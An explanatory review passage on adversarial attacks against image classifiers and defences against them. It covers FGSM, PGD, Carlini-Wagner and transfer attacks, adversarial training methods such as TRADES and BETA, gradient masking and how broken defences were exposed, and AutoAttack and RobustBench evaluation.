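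On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, FGSM halved the accuracy of a standard classifier even at ε = 2, but raising ε as far as 32 reduced accuracy little further. The iterative method worked better at ε below 48, with finer perturbations that left the image recognisable. Because ImageNet has many similar classes, an untargeted attack may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also tried a version that targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability, and it caused the classifier to mislabel most images even at fairly small ε.

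Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had posed, of finding the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. The ℓ2 version of their attack minimises:

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

Z(x′)ᵢ is the model's score for class i before scores are converted into probabilities. With κ = 0, f falls to zero once class t has the top score, leaving only the distance to minimize. A larger κ requires t's score to exceed every other class's by a wider margin. To keep pixel values valid without clipping, the attack expresses each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1, and searches over w. It also searches for the smallest constant c that works, and can start from several random points near the image.

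In MNIST tests with randomly chosen target labels, a margin computed from raw scores succeeded every time, with an average ℓ2 distance of 3.47, while the same margin computed from probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but with a larger average distance of 4.35. Carlini and Wagner explained that the gradient of the target probability is tiny near the original image and grows enormously on the way to the adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is then about a million times too large near the end, so the search does too little to keep the distance small.

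Their attack always succeeded against defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. Earlier attacks had succeeded only 0.5% of the time.

| Attack | Objective | Constraint | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | Highest cross-entropy loss | Fixed ℓ∞ budget, enforced by clipping | Original image |
| PGD | Highest loss, usually cross-entropy | Fixed budget, enforced by projection | Random points in the ε-ball |
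| Carlini-Wagner (ℓ2) | Smallest distance plus a weighted margin loss | A chosen wrong label, with no fixed budget | Near the original image |

Parts of PGD, such as the loss function, can be swapped for others. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network using PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss, the network's accuracy was 46.8%, close to the 45.8% with cross-entropy.

### Attacking one model to fool another

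In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD on a substitute model, called a surrogate. Taking more steps doesn't necessarily help the adversarial examples fool other models. Wang, Ge and colleagues made adversarial examples on ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, and tested them on 13 models, including ResNet-50 and five defences. Single-step FGSM fooled ResNet-50 49.2% of the time and the 13 models 30.3% of the time on average. The basic iterative method fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time but averaged only 27.7% across the 13 models, because the extra steps fitted the perturbation to details of the surrogate.

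Attackers can reduce this overfitting. Adding momentum, a running total of earlier gradients, raised the average to 38.3%. OPS, the best method that transforms the input, reached 91.2% by combining gradients from many transformed and slightly perturbed copies of the image.

These tests used ε = 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that such a large perturbation can damage the image enough to confuse many models, whether or not they share a weakness. When they transferred attacks from ResNet-50 to three other ordinary networks, the success rate of OPS fell from 71.9% at 16/255 to 14.3% at 4/255.

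The choice of surrogate also affects how well adversarial examples transfer. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) reports that networks trained to resist very small perturbations gave the most transferable targeted examples. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) explains that such training makes the surrogate smoother, which helps transfer, but also makes its gradients less similar to the target's, which hurts transfer.

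Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa reported in *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) that adversarially trained models were better surrogates overall. They trained 36 architectures adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions. The transfer tests used both versions of four small architectures as surrogates and of eight larger ones as targets. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet images with a momentum-based method at 16/255. The table gives average accuracy over the targets.

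| Surrogate | Target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 64% | 13% | 51 |
| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 78% | 27% | 52 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78% | 33% | 45 |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 64% | 48% | 16 |

The 13% figure that Awad and colleagues emphasised is low partly because the targets had lower clean accuracy. Measured by points of accuracy lost, adversarially trained surrogates did about equally well against adversarially trained and ordinary targets. Their advantage was large against the adversarially trained targets and modest against the ordinary ones. The surrogates were trained with a budget of only 2/255, so they resemble the "slightly robust" networks of the 2021 work.

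A larger comparison partly contradicts this. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine attacks across 181 models at the usual budgets, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Attacks worked best when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, undefended surrogates raised the average error rate from 6% to 77%, while the best group of defended surrogates raised it to only 28%. Against defended models, undefended surrogates raised it from 12% to 15%, and defended ones raised it to between 19% and 21%. The robustness of the defended surrogate made no consistent difference.

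The perturbation budget probably explains much of the disagreement about transfer to ordinary networks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that, at a budget of 16/255, plain PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary networks 6.2% of the time, while PGD on an adversarially trained transformer fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time. They take this jump as a sign that results at such a large budget overstate transfer.

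The evidence is more consistent for adversarially trained targets, which misclassify more examples when the surrogate is also adversarially trained. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues found that a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 86.0% accuracy on PGD examples from an ordinary network, but only 64.2% on examples from a separately trained PGD network of the same design. Benchmarks of transfer attacks nevertheless kept using only undefended surrogates, which made defended models look safer than they were. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues, the strongest attack on defended CIFAR-10 models raised the error rate by 4.6 percentage points with an undefended surrogate and 17.2 points with a defended one.

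## How does adversarial training work?

Adversarial training runs an attack inside the training loop, so the model learns from adversarial examples made against its own current weights. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM in 2014, giving clean and adversarial images equal weight. Mądry and colleagues replaced FGSM with PGD, trained only on adversarial images, and derived the procedure from a single objective.

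### The min-max objective

The objective is:

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) is the attacker's problem, which PGD tries to solve. E averages this worst-case loss over the images and labels the model may encounter, or in practice over the training set. The min means that training should look for the weights that make this average as low as possible. If S contained only δ = 0, the formula would describe ordinary training.

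Suppose model A has a loss of 0.1 on a clean image and 3.0 on the worst allowed version of it, while model B has losses of 0.4 and 0.9. Model A is better under the ordinary training objective, but model B is better under the min-max objective. Mądry and colleagues trace min-max problems to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on them in the 1930s and 1940s.

### One training step

On CIFAR-10, a single training step goes as follows:

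1. Draw a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point in its ε-ball.
3. Hold the weights fixed and take seven PGD steps on each image.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images against their correct labels, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights.
5. Move the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.
6. Discard the attacked images and draw the next batch.

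The attack has to run again for every batch because each update to the model changes which perturbations work. Mądry and colleagues used only one random start per image at a time, since each image gets a new one on every pass through the data.

The attack takes up most of the computing time. Each PGD step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient. Ordinary training needs one such pair per batch, while adversarial training needs eight with seven PGD steps, or 41 with the 40 steps used on MNIST. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, reran the public CIFAR-10 code on their own hardware, and 205 passes through the data took about 83 hours. For ImageNet, *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes a set-up with 53 workers, including three spares, each with its own graphics card.

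### Danskin's theorem

Step 5 treats the attacked images as fixed, but the worst perturbation depends on the weights and moves when they move. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, says when training can ignore this. Let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss on one image. If a single perturbation δ* is the worst, then:

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

So the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient with respect to the weights, computed with δ* held fixed. This works because δ* already maximizes the loss, so a small allowed shift in δ* can't increase the loss to first order.

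For a model with one weight θ and the loss θδ − δ²/2, the worst perturbation is δ = θ. The worst-case loss is therefore θ²/2, and its slope at θ = 1 is 1. Holding δ at 1 and differentiating the original loss with respect to θ also gives 1. But if the attack stops early at δ = 0.5, the slope is 0.5, and if it stays at δ = 0, the slope is zero and training stalls. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns of this last case, in which a poor solution to the inner problem leaves the outer problem with no direction for updating the weight.

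The theorem requires a loss whose weight gradient changes continuously, but the gradient of a ReLU unit jumps at zero. It also requires a true maximum, and PGD finds only an approximate local maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both problems but argued that training will practically never land exactly on a point where the gradient jumps. They also argued that a local maximum is still the true maximum of some smaller region, so the update at least lowers the loss at that adversarial example. Their stronger evidence was that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily throughout training in their experiments.

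Adversarial training can also go wrong when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that the gradient at any one of them gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed with a counterexample that this is false at any learning rate. To see how this can fail, suppose two perturbations both have a loss of 1, and their weight gradients are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A step of 0.1 against the first gradient changes the weights by (−0.2, −0.1). The first loss falls by 0.5, but the second rises by 0.1, so the worst-case loss is now 1.1.

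According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the remedy Latorre and colleagues proposed combines the gradients from several adversarial examples. In the small case, a third of the first gradient plus two thirds of the second gives (0, 1), and a step against that lowers both losses. On CIFAR-10, the remedy made networks robust faster early in training. PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a layer that rescales its inputs, and Latorre and colleagues wrote that current theory cannot explain why. Those components are standard, so the error in the corollary affects the theory more than the results.

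It is also unclear whether adversarial training converges in general. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that if attacker and defender take turns playing their best response, the game may never converge, even for a linear classifier. The game has a unique equilibrium, which is robust. Real training takes small steps rather than full best responses, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly. *AT-Field* (2026) argues that samples in different batches can also work against each other and keep even the training loss from converging.

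### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. After ordinary training, it correctly classified 99.2% of clean test images and 6.4% of test images altered with FGSM. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, they used a wide residual network. The table shows how the two networks performed after adversarial training.

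| Dataset | Attack | Attacker's gradients come from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | – | 98.8% |
| MNIST | FGSM | The network itself | 95.6% |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | The network itself | 93.2% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | The network itself | 91.8% |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | The network itself | 90.4% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | The network itself | 89.3% |
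| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | A separately trained copy | 95.7% |
| MNIST | FGSM | A different architecture | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | – | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | An ordinary network | 86.0% |

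Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training lowered the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by 7.9 points and raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD by 42.3 points. It lowered the MNIST network's clean accuracy by only 0.4 points.

On both datasets, PGD did less damage to an adversarially trained network when the examples were made on a different network. Ordinary networks had no such protection from each other. When Mądry and colleagues made PGD examples on one ordinary CIFAR-10 network and gave them to another of the same design, the second classified 0.0% correctly. But when the examples were made on an adversarially trained network, an ordinary network classified 79.7% of them correctly, more than an adversarially trained one did.

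Mądry and colleagues also tested budgets other than the one used in training. Both networks were at least as accurate at smaller budgets, but the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed 0.3. No network could stay accurate at 0.5, because an attacker with that budget can turn every image the same uniform grey. The MNIST network was not trained against PGD with an ℓ2 limit, but it stayed fairly accurate against that attack even at a budget of 4.5, where the altered digits can confuse people.

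The MNIST network's weights may explain this behavior. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters. Each of these 3 had a single non-zero weight and so computed ReLU(αx − β) for each pixel, which is zero below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a threshold between the two can remove a change of 0.3 but not a much larger one. The filter's gradient is also zero below the threshold, which can stall a gradient attack, so the ℓ2 result may overstate the network's robustness.

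Building these features into a network by hand didn't work, because PGD fooled the resulting models on every test image. However, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found that converting each pixel to pure black or pure white gave similarly robust MNIST models without adversarial training. Photographs have no such shortcut, which may partly explain why the CIFAR-10 result is so much weaker.

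### Network size

Mądry and colleagues argued that robust classification needs a larger network than ordinary classification does. In ordinary training, a simple boundary such as a straight line may be enough to separate the images, treated as points. That line may still cut through the ε-balls around the images, so adversarial training, which has to separate each whole ball from the balls of other classes, may need a more complicated boundary.

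The first network tested on MNIST had 2 filters in its first layer and 4 in its second, and each later network was twice the size of the one before. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training could make the same networks accurate. No perturbation can change the output of a network that always predicts the same class. As the networks grew, the loss on adversarial examples fell.

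For CIFAR-10 they compared a standard residual network with a version ten times as wide:

| Network | Trained on | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard | FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
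| Wide | FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

With PGD training, the extra width raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but accuracy under PGD attack by only 2.1 points. On this dataset, a bigger network mostly reduced the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

### Guaranteed and measured robustness

Mądry and colleagues wrote that a small adversarial loss gives "a guarantee that no allowed attack will fool the network". That holds if the loss is small at the exact maximum for every image, which cannot be established with PGD. The loss on CIFAR-10 was not small anyway, since 20-step PGD fooled the network on more than half of the test images, a result they called "still far from satisfactory". They measured resistance only to the attacks they tried, and they published the code and invited others to find better attacks.

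Robustness can be checked exactly for small networks. Wong and colleagues trained a small MNIST network against PGD with ε = 0.3, then used mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimisation method, to determine for each test image whether any perturbation within a smaller budget of 0.1 could change the label. At that budget, the network's accuracy was 97.66% against PGD with 10 restarts, but the exact figure was 96.7%, so PGD had missed adversarial examples for about 1% of the images. The calculation was too large to finish in a reasonable time at the full budget of 0.3, or for networks trained on anything bigger than MNIST.

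### Why training on FGSM examples fails

Replacing PGD with FGSM would eliminate most of the computation, but as the CIFAR-10 table shows, networks trained on FGSM examples had no resistance to PGD. Oddly, they were also more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had seen the same effect on ImageNet and named it label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation in one simple, predictable step, so a network that trains on enough of these images can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared with attacks that took several steps or did not use the correct label. It also occurred in the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained in 2014, which leaked 79 labels out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed, because at most values of ε the network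 made far more errors on adversarial examples than on clean ones.

Removing the leak did not make the networks robust. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with a one-step attack that targets the least likely class and so does not use the correct label. At ε = 8/255, the network classified 74.5% of such examples correctly, compared with 27.2% for an ordinary network. When the same attack took several small steps, the adversarially trained network classified 3.0% correctly and the ordinary network 1.8%.

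Tramèr and colleagues explained that a network can reduce its loss on one-step examples in two ways. It can become robust, or it can bend its loss surface near each image so that the gradient there points in an unhelpful direction and the attack produces weak perturbations. The second is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the adversarial examples in place. They found signs of it in the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. One-step perturbations made with that network's own gradients caused an error rate of 26.6%, while those made on an undefended network, without access to the trained one, caused 36.3%.

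Their solution, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the training perturbations from other networks whose weights stay fixed, so the network in training cannot affect the strength of those perturbations. This helped against transfer attacks, and one of their models won the first round of a 2017 defence competition. Mądry and colleagues objected that the method does not defend effectively against attackers with white-box access, because PGD can still reliably find adversarial examples.

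Wong and colleagues revived FGSM training in 2020 with a small change. They started at a random point in the ε-ball, took one step of 1.25ε, and projected the result back into the ball. After 12 minutes of training on CIFAR-10, the model reached 83.8% accuracy on clean images and 46.1% under a 50-step PGD attack with 10 restarts. Without the random start, the same procedure gave 0.00% accuracy under PGD.

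When Wong and colleagues gave PGD training the same modern speed-ups as their FGSM training, it reached 50.7% robust accuracy in 69 minutes. FGSM training was about six times faster but 4.6 points less robust. They described the two methods as equally effective, and FGSM training does match the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD training.

The method could also fail abruptly. With a step of 2ε, an unsuitable learning rate, or too many passes through the data, accuracy under PGD fell to zero during training, which Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked one such collapse in a network trained with plain FGSM. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also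 measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient at each image and the gradient at a random point nearby, which fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass. When this cosine is near 1, the loss is almost linear across the ε-ball and one step is enough to find the worst perturbation, but when it is near 0, FGSM's single gradient gives almost no information about the rest of the ball.

Researchers disagree about why random starts help. Wong and colleagues thought the network needed to see perturbations from the whole ε-ball rather than only its corners, where FGSM always ends up. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD's perturbations into the corners during training. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so variety was not what mattered. They proposed instead that a random start makes the final perturbation shorter on average,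 and that the linear approximation is better over shorter distances. In support of this, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with random starts. (Both runs stopped before any collapse.)

According to *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), successful training depends on the ability to recover from a collapse. In its experiments, FGSM training without random starts succeeded if it switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. This is compatible with the other account, which concerns how to avoid a collapse.

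Random starts only partly prevent the collapse. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, they raised the largest budget at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that random starts delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass to the 70th. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty, GradAlign, that keeps gradients within the ε-ball pointing in similar directions. It prevented collapse even at 32/255, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. Later methods learn better starting points or reuse perturbations from earlier passes. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews these methods and concludes that they still do not adequately explain the collapse.

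### TRADES

The objective used by Mądry and colleagues has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up in return for robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one. They began by splitting the errors a model makes under attack into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across it. For example, a model with 90% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy has a boundary error of 40%.

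Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

min over f of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the model's set of class probabilities for the image x, and x′ ranges over the ε-ball around x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second term compares the model's prediction on the clean image with the most different prediction it makes on any image in the ball, usually using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The second term does not depend on the correct label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. The weight 1/λ controls the trade-off between the two terms.

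The training loop also changes how it uses PGD, which now searches for the image x′ whose prediction differs most from that of the clean image x, regardless of the correct label. The two predictions are identical at x′ = x and the gradient is zero there, so each search starts from a tiny random shift of x.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a medium-sized residual network, on CIFAR-10 with different weights and an ε of 0.031, and tested it with 20-step PGD:

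| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Most of the gain in robust accuracy came from raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1, which added 18.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.3. Raising it from 1 to 5 added 6.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3.

The TRADES paper also gives an artificial case in which clean accuracy and robustness conflict completely. The inputs lie on a line, and the correct label alternates between strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips has no clean error, but every input is within ε of one with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker. As 1/λ grows, TRADES moves towards this constant answer. The smallest MNIST networks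 also ended up giving a constant answer under PGD training.

A wide residual network trained with TRADES at 1/λ = 6 had 84.9% accuracy on clean inputs and 56.6% under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the network from Mądry and colleagues. With 1,000 attack steps, the TRADES network's accuracy fell only to 56.4%. A TRADES entry also won the 2018 NeurIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge against about 2,000 submissions. The theory behind TRADES covers two-class problems, and Zhang and colleagues described the multiclass version as a heuristic.

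The advantage of TRADES may be smaller than these figures suggest. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) compared it with PGD training on a ResNet-18, using the best checkpoint from each training run. Under 40-step PGD, TRADES scored 47.8% and PGD training scored 45.9%. Under APGD, a stronger version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, TRADES scored 43.3% and PGD training scored 44.4%.

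### Separate objectives for attacker and defender

Robey and colleagues raised a more basic objection, which applies to most adversarial training. The defender wants few wrong labels and the attacker wants many, but counting wrong labels gives no useful gradient, so both use cross-entropy instead. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error. A wrong label therefore always means a high loss, but the attacker can raise the loss without causing a wrong label.

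Replacing classification error with cross-entropy is safe for the defender, because cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it limits the error. The attacker has no such guarantee, because raising an upper bound need not raise the error. The model may still classify the image correctly under the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy, in which case the defender trains on an image that is not an adversarial example.

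The same mismatch explains why PGD with other losses had already beaten PGD with cross-entropy as a test. What Robey and colleagues added was a change to training. In their version, the attacker maximises the margin by which a wrong class j beats the correct class y:

M_j = f_j(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ)

The attacker searches for the best δ separately for each wrong class and keeps the one with the largest margin. If the largest possible margin is positive, that perturbation changes the label; otherwise, no adversarial example exists within the budget. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the attacker maximises the margin while the defender still minimises cross-entropy on the perturbed image.

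The attack is called BETA, for "best targeted attack". On CIFAR-10 it runs nine searches per image, one for each wrong class, where PGD runs one. The statement about the largest margin also assumes that the maximum is found exactly, but BETA searches for it with gradient steps, so it can miss adversarial examples for the same reason PGD can.

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with 10-step attacks and found that BETA and PGD gave nearly the same robustness at their best checkpoints. Accuracy under APGD was 44.3% with BETA and 44.4% with PGD, although clean accuracy was higher with BETA, at 85.4% against 83.7%. By the end of training, accuracy under 40-step PGD had fallen from 45.9% to 39.5% for the PGD-trained network, a decline known as robust overfitting, but only from 45.2% to 45.0% for the BETA-trained one. Robey and colleagues take this as evidence that the wrong objective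 causes robust overfitting. Saving the best checkpoint can avoid most of that loss without BETA's extra searches.

BETA worked better for testing finished models. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks then available, 30 steps of BETA gave accuracy figures within 0.2 points of those from AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, run for 100 steps with five restarts.

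## How can a defence be shown to work?

When an attack fails to fool a network, either the network is robust or the attack is too weak. Strictly defined, robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing it is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no efficient general method is known. An attack can miss perturbations that would fool the model, so accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A mathematical proof can provide a lower bound.

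A single working attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, while the defender has to show that no attack can work.

### A step function in front of the network

A common reason for overestimating robustness is gradient masking, where the gradients no longer lead the attacker to the adversarial examples. One-step adversarial training can cause it by accident, and developers can also design it into a model, knowingly or not.

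Suppose a classifier takes one pixel value x and gives the right label whenever the score 4x − 2.2 is positive. A developer puts a step function in front of it that rounds x to the nearest tenth. For a pixel value of 0.63, the classifier receives 0.6 and the score is 0.2, so the label is right. After a tiny change, the pixel still rounds to 0.6, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Yet lowering the pixel to 0.54, which is within a budget of 0.1, makes the rounded value 0.5 and the score −0.2, so the label is wrong.

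The attacker can get around this by computing the score with the real rounding function but computing the gradient as if rounding did nothing. The slope is then 4, as it would be without the defence. Steps of 0.03 take the pixel from 0.63 to 0.60, 0.57 and 0.54, where the defended model fails. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced this technique for attacking defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and called it Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Any smooth function that stays close to the rounding function can replace it in the gradient calculation. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack often needs more steps.

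### Defences that fell in 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team's new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, resembles the rounding example. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers had reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, but an attack using the approximate gradient reduced this to 0%. Other defences changed the image at random before classifying it, which makes any single gradient unreliable. The developers of one such defence had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the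 gradient over many random changes and reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%.

The two defences that did not rely on masking were PGD adversarial training and a variant of it. The PGD-trained network from Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under perturbations of up to 0.031, in line with the original claim. It is an ordinary network with no step functions or random parts, so an attacker can follow its gradients to adversarial examples. It was also trained against a strong attack, which matters a great deal. The developers of thermometer encoding combined it with adversarial training against a weaker attack and reported 80% accuracy, but the new attack cut that to 30%, well below the 47% from PGD training alone.

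After this, researchers increasingly tested their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences, chosen to cover a range of ideas. Nearly all of the original papers had tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all 13 defences using only known techniques.

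Some of the causes were mundane. One defence applied an exponential and then a logarithm to its scores. The two operations cancel out mathematically, but computing them made the gradients numerically unstable. Its developers had reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, where no network can stay accurate. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unstable step and strengthened the attack, which cut the defence's accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from a reported 57% to below 5%.

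Another defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image then make the loss jump, so an attacker can't rely on the gradient at any one point. Averaging gradients over 20,000 random nearby points let an attack cut accuracy from a reported 13.1% to 0%, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for a version with adversarial training. The defence had made adversarial training worse, as happened with thermometer encoding, probably because PGD could no longer find good adversarial examples to train on.

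### Warning signs

These defences are now history, but the checks that came out of their failures are still useful. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masked gradients:

| Sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps | The longer search has probably got stuck |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can |
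| Attacks with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fail | Without a limit, the attacker can swap in a different image |
| Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | A gradient search should beat 100,000 random guesses |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does |

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its developers' own tests. Adversarial examples transferred from another model lowered its accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%. Passing all five checks is weaker evidence than failing one, since gradients can be misleading in ways that the list doesn't cover.

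### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Much of the trouble came from researchers setting up their own attacks badly. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed test with no settings to tune. It runs four attacks in sequence and counts the defence as failing on an image if any of them succeeds.

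The first is APGD with the cross-entropy loss. It starts with a step size of 2ε and halves it when too few steps are raising the loss or when the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it resumes from the best point found so far. These adjustments guard against a badly chosen step size.

The second is APGD with a different loss, and it guards against models with very large scores. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 100 leaves every label the same, but can push the top probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the cross-entropy gradient to zero. The new loss, the difference of logits ratio, is:

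DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Here z_y is the correct class's score. For scores of 5, 3 and 1 with the first class correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5. AutoAttack uses a version that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so it doesn't depend on maximising a loss within a fixed budget. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's output scores, so it can succeed where the gradients are useless.

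Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. They measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and the gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. The individual attacks often failed badly. For example, one network had 89.48% accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy loss but 0.00% against APGD with DLR loss. Square Attack was the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks on all nine MNIST networks.

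RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It uses the usual ℓ∞ budgets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the organisers run the test. Entrants need a public paper and must normally share their model's weights. Croce and colleagues excluded models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimisation loop while classifying, because no standard test was reliable for them. The leaderboard may therefore omit some defences that work.

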